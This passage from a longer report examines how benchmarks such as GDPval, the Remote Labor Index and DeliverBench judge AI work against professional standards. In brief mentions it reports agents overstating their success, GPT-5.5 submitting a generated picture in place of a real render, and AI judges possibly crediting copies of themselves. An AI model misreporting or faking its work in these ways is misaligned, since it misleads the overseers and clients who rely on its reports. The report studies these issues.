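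Chance is a weaker explanation for Fable 5.2's result. If the November test had about as many tasks and the model failed them all, the probability of that happening by chance would be only about three in a thousand, assuming the 41.3% success rate it had on the Remote Labor Index. More likely, Epoch's tasks are harder than the average freelance project, or its standard is stricter.

Epoch's standard may be strict, because it counts an output that needs revision as a failure, and employers revise a great deal of work by good employees. Ho writes that his own articles usually get many helpful comments from colleagues. A new employee could also ask questions and would learn from the corrections to her first report, but the models had one attempt and no help. We would need scores for employees' first drafts on the same rubrics to know how much of the shortfall is due to the models. But the pilot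 experiment and the cluttered graph would be poor work by almost any standard.

Epoch's staff judge work that they need themselves, which is an advantage over the freelance tests. They know what the work is for and would use it if it were good enough, as they did with the charts. The test is also fairly easy to repeat. Six models with 11 tasks each produce 66 outputs, while the Remote Labor Index needs 240 for a single system, and Epoch published its second round within a month of the first.

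Epoch's test wasn't independent. Its staff chose the tasks, wrote the standard and decided whether AI could do their own jobs, and outsiders can't easily check their judgment. They might be harsh because they take pride in their work, or lenient because they study AI progress for a living. Epoch is also an unusual employer. Its staff work on research, data and code, so its results may hardly apply to an insurance office, where the work is more routine but the systems are older and the files less tidy.

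### When the work is AI research

AI companies are especially interested in automating AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both.

Using unpublished questions solves a problem that affects SWE-Lancer, because a model can't have learned the answers from published papers. The judges also knew these questions better than anybody else. But they may have favored their own way of answering them, and each question is useful only for a short time, until the researchers write it up. With two failures out of two, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 78%, so the study is more useful for showing what went wrong than for estimating a percentage.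 The agents could write and run the code but fell short on the research it was for, much as GPT-6 Astra did in its pilot experiment.

A test scored numerically, rather than by anyone's opinion of a paper, had a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to invent a new way of training AI models. Their attempts were compared with a recent method that human researchers had developed and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. They also overstated their success. As with Kirgis and colleagues' questions, the test depends on the answer being new to the model, so Epoch will need a new human discovery for each generation of models.

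Anthropic's own figures look much more favorable to AI. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate isn't a success rate, and because people supervised the work, it isn't the share that Claude did from start to finish either. An agent could lead a project for a week and still need a researcher to notice that a fifth of the answers were blank. The estimate is therefore compatible with the failures on complete research projects that Kirgis and colleagues found.

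This measure comes closer than any other in this family to showing how much work AI does inside a real company. It covers Anthropic's everyday work, with its actual staff, tools and deadlines, while Epoch has 11 tasks and Kirgis and colleagues have two questions. But the figure is also the least independent, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. A model rating who led a project may give too much credit to another copy of itself, or accept an agent's confident report without checking it. The second error is a serious possibility because Owen and Bye found that agents overstate their results. Anthropic also sells the system it is measuring, although a high figure isn't purely good publicity for a company that warns about the dangers of self-improving AI.

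The rise since February is probably more trustworthy than the level. If the ratings had always been double what they should be, the true figures would be 13% in August and less than half a percent in February, and Claude's share would still have grown at least 26-fold. But the ratings would overstate the growth if they became more generous over the six months. They might have, since by August Claude was doing more of the work and had probably written more of the records that a rater would read.

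## How does AI do on tasks that professionals write to resemble their work?

By early 2026, judges preferred the best model's work to the professional's in most comparisons on GDPval, the best-known test of this kind. AI does worse on tests with cluttered files, specialist software or instructions that change partway through. Researchers can choose which occupations to cover when they write the tasks themselves or pay professionals to write them. By contrast, Epoch AI could test only the work its own staff do, and the Remote Labor Index depends on what freelancers had in their files.

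### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in September 2025 and named it after gross domestic product. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, government and health care. The researchers chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, except retail trade, which contributed only four. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, they had GPT-4o label every task that O*NET lists for each occupation. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on tasks that O*NET rates as relevant, important or frequent. People in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

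Many of the occupations in GDPval, the benchmark described in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), are office jobs in fields such as law, accounting and software development. GDPval also includes registered nurses, concierges, recreation workers and police supervisors, but its tasks cover only what these people do at a computer. A nurse's task might be to write a care plan. Up to 40% of an included occupation's work can be physical, and GDPval leaves that work out.

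The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation, 14 on average, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the writer's own deliverable. Some tasks are based on an existing document, and others on one the writer made for the test. At least three people reviewed every task, and the writers revised it in response. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI made 220 of them public, five per occupation, and used these for the scores it published at launch. A task takes an experienced professional seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks.

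### A quote for medical equipment

In one of the public tasks, as Brand and Burnham summarize it, an account manager at a company that makes medical equipment has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to submit the quote as an Excel file. The quote must follow certain World Health Organization standards, which the model has to find on the web.

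To write a good quote, the model has to match each requested item to a product on the price list, work out what the standards require, and get the totals right. An expert in the occupation then ranks the model's quote against the professional's without knowing which is which, so the model can lose with a correct quote if the professional's is easier to read, or win despite a small error if the professional's has a worse one.

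The task leaves out work where an account manager's judgment would matter more. On the job, she might phone the client to ask why the order includes twice as many monitors as beds, or remember that this client always expects a discount. In the test, all the information needed is in the request, the spreadsheet or a public web page.

### GDPval scores since launch

The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, followed instructions and calculated more accurately but lost mainly on formatting. More than half of the PDF files it made contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check them before finishing. It inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The critic that the Center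 for AI Safety added to the Remote Labor Index works in much the same way, so this result roughly indicates how much such checking can help.

By February 2026, the top score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Brand and Burnham break this down into 60% wins and 14% ties, so judges preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's. With that many ties, a model that did as well as the professionals on these tasks would score 57%. A later figure of 83%, for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, comes secondhand from the Argus Report, a news site.

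GPT-6 Astra has no official GDPval score. OpenAI left the test out of the tables in its September announcement, and the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had reported no result. OpenAI may regard the test as nearly saturated. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that it has no upper limit, because stronger models could replace the professionals as the standard of comparison, but the test would then only compare models with each other. Brand and Burnham point out that some tasks may leave little room to improve on the professional's work. For example, a reply to a question about a pension plan can be only so much better than a correct and polite one.

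### Why GDPval-AA can't show parity with people

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. An AI judge compares two models' deliverables for the same task, and the company turns the results into Elo ratings. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* with 1,890 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 1,769.

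Only the gap between two ratings is meaningful. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The 121-point gap in June means that Claude Opus 4.8 should win about 67% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged, and GDPval-AA includes no human work, so a model rated 1,890 could be far better or far worse than a professional. The Elo scores on the Remote Labor Index avoid this problem because they include professionals.

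Professionals could be added to the GDPval-AA scale using results from OpenAI's version, but the estimate would be valid only if the AI judge had the same preferences as human experts and the model performed equally well in both setups. On OpenAI's version, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort won 50% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 21%. Counting a tie as half a win gives 60.5%, which would place the professional about 74 Elo points below GPT-5.2. However, Artificial Analysis runs every model in its own scaffold, and an AI judge may penalize a spreadsheet that is awkward to use less than an accountant would.

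Relative ratings can still show whether a new model is better than an old one. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version of GDPval-AA. This gap means the older model would win 56% of their comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns (rounds of output and tool use) per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped too early. But it was about 90 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's test of projects that last several weeks, so it was not a weaker model overall. The drop on GDPval-AA may still be another reason why OpenAI published no GDPval score.

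### Finding the right file

GDPval gives the model only the files it needs, while APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files as well. In one of APEX-Agents' 480 tasks, a lawyer has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The folder contains a description of the breach and articles about the GDPR, along with files about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe. A model that uses the wrong file could write a well-reasoned answer based on a law that doesn't apply.

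Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks, and Mercor used AI models to help make them harder. Experts needed about two hours per task in the sample they completed. About 90% of the tasks call for a written answer rather than a file. An AI judge checks each result against a list of facts it should contain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

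This 30% is far below the 74% on GDPval that month, although these tasks take people less than a third as long as GDPval's. Brand and Burnham think the scaffold partly explains the low score. It gave the models 79 separate tools, many of which only repackaged standard programming tools the models could already use. They suspect a coding agent such as Claude Code would have done better. If so, 30% understates what even the models of that time could do. The figure is also old by the standards of this field.

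### Specialist software and three levels of difficulty

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Agents' Last Exam*, published in June, to test a broad range of work without human judges. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, and the researchers turned these into tasks that software can check. There are 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Of these tasks, 150 are public and 323 were still awaiting a final check. In one task, the model has to cut a running cheetah out of one video and place it convincingly in another.

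For many tasks, the scoring program first checks whether the work meets a required condition, then measures its quality. For example, a model that plans the path of a cutting machine scores zero if the path causes a collision, however accurate the rest of the path is. Sun and colleagues report both the average score, which includes partial credit, and the share of tasks with full marks. They also sort the public tasks into three tiers. The table gives the results for two of the strongest systems in June.

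| Tier | Tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex: full marks | GPT-5.5: average score | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code: full marks | Fable 5: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term: current agents can partly complete them | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 | 34.3% | 63.4 |
| Full-Spectrum: at least one from each field | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 | 20.9% | 34.1 |
| Last-Exam: the hardest | 38 | 0% | 11.2 | 0% | 5.2 |

The middle tier is the most useful for judging breadth, because the researchers chose its tasks without regard to whether agents succeeded or failed at them. No system got full marks on more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier. But they put tasks in that tier because most agents failed them, so scores near zero were almost guaranteed.

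Sun and colleagues classified Claude Opus 4.7's failures and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, rather than from trouble operating the software. Agents often wrote a quick script where an expert would have opened a specialist program.

Newer models score higher, but the published figures are hard to compare with those from June. In September, OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra without stating whether this was the average score or the share of tasks with full marks. It is probably the average, because the same table lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%. That is much closer to Fable 5's average score in June, which works out at about 40 across the three tiers, than to the 22% of tasks on which it got full marks.

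In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If GPT-6 Astra's score was still 59.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59%. Fable 5.2's score excludes nine tasks on which another model did some or all of the work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on this benchmark, although Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index.

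### Routine work with things the agent must not do

Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, built AutomationBench to test more routine office work. Artificial Analysis runs 657 private tasks from it, covering finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The agent works in simulated business applications and has to figure out how to operate each one.

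Each task has a list of objectives and some guardrails, which are actions the agent must avoid. A sales task might require the agent to update customer records and email everyone whose contract is about to end, but forbid it to email customers who have opted out. One forbidden email would reduce the score for the whole task to zero. This rule makes sense for work that affects other people, such as the newsletter that ChatGPT Atlas nearly sent too early.

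GPT-6 Astra had the best average score in September 2026, at 68.5% with partial credit. It met every objective without breaking a guardrail on 41.6% of tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 32.1%. This stricter measure is the better guide to end-to-end automation, since someone would have to find and finish the incomplete tasks. Scores on it have risen quickly from the 18.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol.

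### Projects that change as they go

All of these tasks have fixed instructions, but a client may send new figures in the third week of a project or change her mind about the furniture. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested how agents handle such changes. Thirteen experts supplied records of projects that had taken weeks or months, including an audit, a legal contract and the interior design of a home. The researchers rebuilt 11 of these projects as sequences of 6 to 21 subtasks, 150 in total.

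The agent keeps the same workspace throughout, and its later work builds on its earlier files, including any mistakes in them. Almost two thirds of the input files arrive after the project starts, and simulated clients respond to what the agent submits. An AI judge scores each subtask, then the final package, using criteria that the experts reviewed.

Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.0 points out of 100 for final packages, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. Opus 5's subtasks averaged 79.8, and half of them scored at least 90. All seven systems scored between 11 and 19 points lower on final packages than on subtasks. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because final packages have to pass extra checks, such as whether their files agree with one another, but the files also show real failures.

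Two agents recorded a client's change but failed to carry it through to the rest of their work. In a financial project, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 wrote the correct amount in a note about the change but left the old one in the table used for the calculations. In the interior design project, the client wanted a chest of drawers instead of a dressing table. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded the request, but its final list of decisions still included the dressing table.

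Agents can also repair their mistakes. In a project that traced financial transactions, Opus 5 failed to submit a workbook and scored zero for that subtask. During the next subtask, it found that the file was missing and rebuilt the workbook with 3,327 transactions. Its final package scored 84.1. Multiplying the chances of getting each part right, as in the earlier ten-part example, underestimates the chance that an agent able to fix earlier parts will complete the whole project.

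With only 11 projects, one unusual result moves the average by several points, so Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence that it is the better model. Liu and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models could probably score higher than 65.0 by November.

### How would a person score?

A score of 65 on DeliverBench is hard to interpret without knowing what an experienced auditor or lawyer would score under the same rules. GDPval avoids this problem by comparing AI directly with professionals. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Baidu also had people do the tasks. These were 100 requests for documents, spreadsheets and slides of the kind an office might give an assistant or intern. They took people 2.3 hours on average and had an average price of $6.86. A program awards points for each requirement the work meets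 and deducts points for damage the user would have to repair.

The people scored 27.79 and the best AI model 17.91. The model earned about 64% as many points as people did, but a reader who saw only its score might conclude that AI can do almost none of this work. The scoring is evidently so strict that ordinary workers lose most of the points. Other tests that report low scores for AI and have no human baseline could be strict in the same way. Zhou and colleagues tested models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, which are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

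### What written tasks gain and lose

| Test | Source of the tasks | Number | Human time | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | 1,320 | 7 hours on average | A judge rates the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026; 83%, GPT-5.4, March 2026 (secondhand) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | 480 | About 2 hours | The answer contains the required facts | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
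| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects, adapted | 1,490 | Days or weeks for the original projects | Mostly a program's checks, with partial credit or full marks only | About 64.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 (probably partial credit) |
| AutomationBench | Zapier | 657 private tasks | No figure | Every objective met and no guardrail broken | 41.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| DeliverBench | Experts' past projects, rebuilt | 11 projects, 150 subtasks | Weeks or months for the original projects | Points for the final package | 65.0 out of 100, Claude Opus 5, November 2026 |
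| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Office workers' requests, adapted | 100 | 2.3 hours on average | A program's checks | 17.91 points, best AI model, 2026 (people: 27.79) |

Written tasks cover far more kinds of work than commissioned ones. Sun and colleagues sorted other tests into 55 fields and found that GDPval covers 16 and the Remote Labor Index 14. They chose the fields themselves, so the list suits their own test best. But GDPval covers nurses, pharmacists and social workers, whose work would be hard to find on a freelance platform.

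Tests with automatic scoring are also much easier to repeat. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis separately published AutomationBench scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, and their scores for each model are within 1.5 points of each other. GDPval is harder to repeat, partly because more than half of its tasks rely on the live web. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks require a view of something that has since happened, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that attempts such a task today can look up what happened, which the professional could not do.

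The instructions in these tasks are more complete than those most employees get. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the request contained less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal information, a company's own software or communication with other people. Salespeople and social workers spend much of their time on such tasks. DeliverBench includes some communication, but its simulated clients follow rules and can only reveal facts that an expert wrote down in advance, so they can't ask for something the expert didn't anticipate.

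Clear instructions probably raise scores, while choosing difficult tasks lowers them. Zhou and colleagues began with 1,715 proposed tasks and removed the unclear, short and simple ones, although a typical office has plenty of short and simple work. Mercor used AI models to make its tasks harder. No one has measured the combined effect of these choices, so a score of 30% or 60% on such a test can't be read as the share of anyone's working week that AI could do.

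Automatic scoring also changes the kind of work being tested. Sun and colleagues would reject, for example, a task to design a role-playing game with monsters, because no program can measure how good the result is. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Reproducing a game requires much of the same technical skill, but it leaves out the decisions that a game designer is paid to make.

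## What counts as professional quality, and who can judge it?

Researchers who test AI on paid work use five standards of quality: whether a reasonable client would accept the work, whether an expert prefers it to a professional's, whether it meets a list of criteria, whether it passes an automatic test, and whether an employer would accept it from a colleague. The same piece of work can meet one standard and fail another.

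| Standard | Who judges | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by a reasonable client | Trained evaluators who also see the professional's work | Remote Labor Index | Defects that take a long time to find |
| Blind preference | Experts in the occupation | GDPval | Whether either deliverable is good enough to use |
| Rubric | Freelancers, experts or an AI model | UpBench | Anything that nobody wrote down in advance |
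| Automatic test | A program | SWE-Lancer | Poor work that gives the right result, and good work that the test's author didn't expect |
| Employer's standard for staff | The employer's own staff | Epoch Automation Reports | Whether other employers would agree |

The same model can score over 50% or zero on the same tasks, depending on the standard. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a valuation model in Excel. The tasks take a banker five hours on average. The best model, GPT-5.4, earned a little over half of the points on the rubrics. About 16% of its deliverables scored high enough to count as needing only light edits, and 2% met every criterion that bankers had marked as critical. Bankers also rated how close the work was to something they would send to their boss, and they found none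 of GPT-5.4's work ready to send as it was. That last result is hard to interpret without knowing how they would rate a junior banker's first draft.

### How evaluators judge a freelance project

An evaluator on the Remote Labor Index first reads the brief and looks at the professional's deliverable. She then opens the AI's files in a web viewer that can display dozens of formats. Mazeika and colleagues ask her to judge as a reasonable client would, not by her own taste, and to choose one of three ratings:

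1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or its quality is much lower, so a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The AI's work meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

Three evaluators work independently, and each explains their rating in writing. The majority decides, and ratings of 2 and 3 both count toward the automation rate. Evaluators have up to 20 minutes but take 11.4 on average, partly because they can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable.

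The comparison isn't blind, because evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's. Their training also covers common AI mistakes, such as unreadable text inside images. Both could make them harsher on the AI. In the AI's favor, however, they must not penalize it for small flaws or minor omissions similar to those in the professional's work.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly every deliverable failed in 2025, so chance alone would produce almost the same agreement. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables, without opening any files, would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), nearly always because both said no. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether the evaluators recognized good work.

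Mazeika and colleagues' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that the evaluators had passed. Two of the researchers also judged one AI deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. With no errors in 50, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. Manus's top score of 2.5% would have been about 8% if the evaluators had wrongly failed 5.8% of its rejected deliverables. The checks could also remove every mistaken pass but only a few mistaken failures.

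Evaluators agreed less often when they judged which of two AI deliverables was closer to acceptable. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three possible answers, though they rarely picked opposite winners. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the main rating to fall too as AI improves and glaring errors become rarer, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. For a system that passes 41.3% of projects, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in November 2026, two people guessing at that rate would agree only about 52% of the time. Agreement of 94% would then be strong evidence of good judging, but the 94.4% measured in 2025 can't be assumed to apply to such a system.

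### Preference and the severity of failures

GDPval's experts spent much longer on their judgments, over an hour per comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues showed them the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables to rank. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style, so an expert could sometimes guess who had done the work. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

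On GDPval, pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. This is lower than the figure for the Remote Labor Index, but it is probably a better measure of how much the judges really agreed. Wins and losses were much closer to even on GDPval, so experts who chose at random would have agreed only a little more than half the time. The experts evidently shared some idea of good work, though many results depended on which expert judged.

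An expert who prefers one deliverable may think that both are usable, or that neither is. To find out how bad the losing work was, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | About 3% |
| Bad and unfit for use | About 26% |
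| Acceptable but weaker than the professional's | About 48% |
| Better than the professional's, contrary to the first expert's view | About 23% |

About seven in ten of the losing deliverables were probably usable. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most 18% of all its deliverables both lost and were unfit for use. GPT-5 would have scored much higher if experts had judged only whether the work was acceptable, rather than which deliverable they preferred.

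But the same ratings imply that almost 2% of all GPT-5's work was catastrophic. An insurer that sent out 1,000 such letters a week would have to find nearly 20 dangerous ones. The win-or-tie rate counts each of these as one loss, the same as a slightly cluttered slide. We can't tell whether GPT-5's work was more dangerous than a person's, because experts didn't rate the severity of the professionals' losing work.

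### Good looks and hidden errors

In an interview for *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who worked on the Remote Labor Index, gave the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for. She also said that evaluators sometimes preferred AI's logos to people's, partly because polished images sway them. That preference is reasonable for a logo, since looks are most of what the client is buying, but a window also has to fit the wall.

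The same problem may have affected GDPval's results. In 2025, experts liked Claude Opus 4.1 best. It stood out for its formatting and layout, but GPT-5 was more accurate. That doesn't prove that experts overlooked errors, because clients care about formatting too.

Lau and colleagues found a clearer case in investment banking. Claude Opus 4.6 made financial models that looked promising, but it had typed in most of the key values as fixed numbers instead of calculating them with formulas. Every number shown in such a file can be correct, but the totals won't update when a banker changes an assumption, such as the purchase price. In another deliverable, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of expected cost savings to a company's revenue, which overstated the size of the merged business. A reader who looked over the layout and skimmed the totals could miss both errors.

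### Why a client might refuse work that meets the rubric

A rubric should protect against this by making the grader check specific things, but it can only cover what somebody thought to write down. On UpBench, Yi and colleagues told the experts who wrote the rubrics to avoid words such as "professional" and "high-quality", and to choose criteria that a grader could check in a minute or two. Graders had to judge the work only on these criteria. These rules leave less room for personal taste, though the researchers didn't measure how often graders agreed. They acknowledge that a real client also cares about polish, taste and communication.

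The brief for the bathroom project has many requirements that would make good criteria under these rules, such as the number of renders, their minimum size of 1,200 pixels on the longer side, and a 3D source file. An AI system could meet all of these with ugly pictures and a useless 3D model. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics in early tests of the Remote Labor Index but gave them up because some deliverables, especially in design, met the criteria but weren't up to professional standards.

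Long rubrics create another problem, because a fatal error may lower the score very little. Lau and colleagues' rubrics average 150 criteria, weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). A deliverable's score is the weight of the criteria it meets as a percentage of the total weight. If the average weight were 5, the total would be 750, and a deliverable that failed only one critical criterion would score 98.7. Lau and colleagues warn that even work scoring above 95 may not be ready for a client.

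Partial credit has a similar effect. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), 94.2% of 770 attempts at biological data analysis earned some credit on a rubric, but few passed a strict check of the final answer. Attempts with very high rubric scores were more likely to have the right answer, but small and moderate differences in score didn't reliably indicate scientific quality.

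Some qualities may be impossible to turn into criteria in advance. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, lists judgment, persuasiveness and the weighing of arguments as possible examples. A grader can easily check that a memo cites the right statute, but it's much harder to write a criterion for whether the memo would persuade a court.

Automatic tests leave even less to opinion, but they can also reject good work. OpenAI found that programmers had written some coding tests to check for one particular change to the code, so a model that fixed the same problem in a different way could fail. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier study in which experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by AI agents to do things on websites. The study found that fixed rules had counted too few of the attempts as successes.

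### Can an AI model judge the work?

Human evaluation is slow and expensive. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, each evaluated three times at 11.4 minutes per evaluation, so judging one AI system takes about 137 hours. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opens the human's and the AI's deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's.

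It first adjusted this judge on four older models, setting a single threshold so that the judge would pass about the same share of deliverables as people had (3.3%). It then ran the judge on two newer models.

| Model, July 2026 | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

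The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, but people had accepted only 15, so at least 28 of those it passed were ones people had rejected. The adjustment on older models didn't prevent this because it matched only the number of passes. When nearly all the work is obviously bad, a judge can get that number right just by rejecting almost everything. Newer models' work is harder to judge because it often looks good and its faults are deeper in the files.

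GPT-5.5's bathroom design is the best example of a flaw that a judge will miss by looking only at the picture. The picture showed a nice bathroom, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A render is supposed to be a picture that software calculates from a 3D model, so that the client sees the room that the builder will build. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the model in a 3D program and notice that it doesn't match the picture.

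Operating this kind of software is still among AI agents' weakest skills, so the AI judge has the same weaknesses as the systems it grades. GPT-5.5 had worked with a critic agent, but the fake still ended up in the final deliverable.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It could help researchers find out cheaply whether a new model is better than an old one, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how much freelance work AI can do.

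Automated judges do much better on narrow questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge and a person made the same decision on 96% of 941 rubric items. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was about 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lau and colleagues' judge agreed with bankers on 88.2% of criteria, while bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%. But even a judge that applies every criterion correctly will miss faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

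Automated judges have had mixed results when choosing the better piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge that compared AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. However, that test had ten pairs of reports, and AI wrote both reports in each pair, so a preference for AI writing over human writing couldn't have affected the result.

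Experts in *LitReview Arena* (2026) ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI systems, but the automated judge gave the human reviews an Elo score of 310 on overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. With a gap that wide, the judge would almost never choose a human review over one of GPT-5.2's. It was moderately good at recognizing whether a review covered the expected papers, but it seems to have scored fluent writing as good analysis.

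AI judges may also favor work by related models. Patwardhan and colleagues built their grader on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when it graded OpenAI's own stronger models. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* lists other known biases, such as favoring longer answers or answers in a particular position. Running the judge twice doesn't reveal these biases, because a biased judge can give the same wrong verdict both times. Expert judgment is still the reference standard for open-ended professional work, according to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents and the tests for them.

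### Are the human standards fair?

The professionals' work may be mediocre. Mazeika and colleagues didn't select for excellence, but they checked that a reasonable client would accept every deliverable, and clients had already paid for most of them. A mediocre reference makes the test easier for AI, because evaluators excuse the same flaws in the AI's work. So if the references are weak, the automation rate overstates how often AI does excellent work, but it still fairly measures how often AI does the kind of work clients were buying.

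Weak references are a bigger problem for GDPval, which doesn't separately require the work to be usable. If the professional's file is poor, an AI system can win with a file that is better but still poor. This is probably uncommon because the professionals were experienced, but no one has measured how often it happens.

The evaluators also aren't the clients who paid for the work. They won't have to live with the result, and in a bathroom design, for example, they may miss a wrong measurement that the client would discover when the builder arrived. This would make scores too high. Other differences could make scores too low. Evaluators see the professional's version next to the AI's, while most clients would see only the AI's and might accept it. A client could also ask for changes. We don't know which effect is larger. One way to find out would be to deliver AI work to clients who had agreed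 to take part, and record whether they accepted it, asked for changes or wanted their money back.

Finally, professionals fail too. The Remote Labor Index included only finished, acceptable professional work, so every human deliverable in it counts as a success. A client who hires someone new has no such guarantee. In Toloka's test, only 53.2% of newly hired freelancers' deliverables were ready for a client. If new freelancers matched the Remote Labor Index's reference work about that often, Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% would be more than three quarters of theirs.

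That comparison is rough, because Toloka used easier tasks, a different standard and inexpensive freelancers. A client can also look at a freelancer's earlier work before hiring and ask for a correction afterward. But the objection is correct that 100% is the wrong target, which makes a low score look less damning. The objection doesn't excuse a fake render, which a client might pay for and only later find useless.

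### What a credible claim of quality must report

A company that announces that its AI does "professional-quality" work should report at least the following:

- **The question and the pass mark.** "Better than the professional's" and "good enough to send" are different claims.
- **The judges and their working conditions.** Readers need to know the judges' expertise, how long they spent, whether they knew which work was the AI's, and whether they opened the working files or only looked at pictures.
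- **Agreement together with the pass rate.** Without the pass rate, nobody can tell how much agreement chance would produce.
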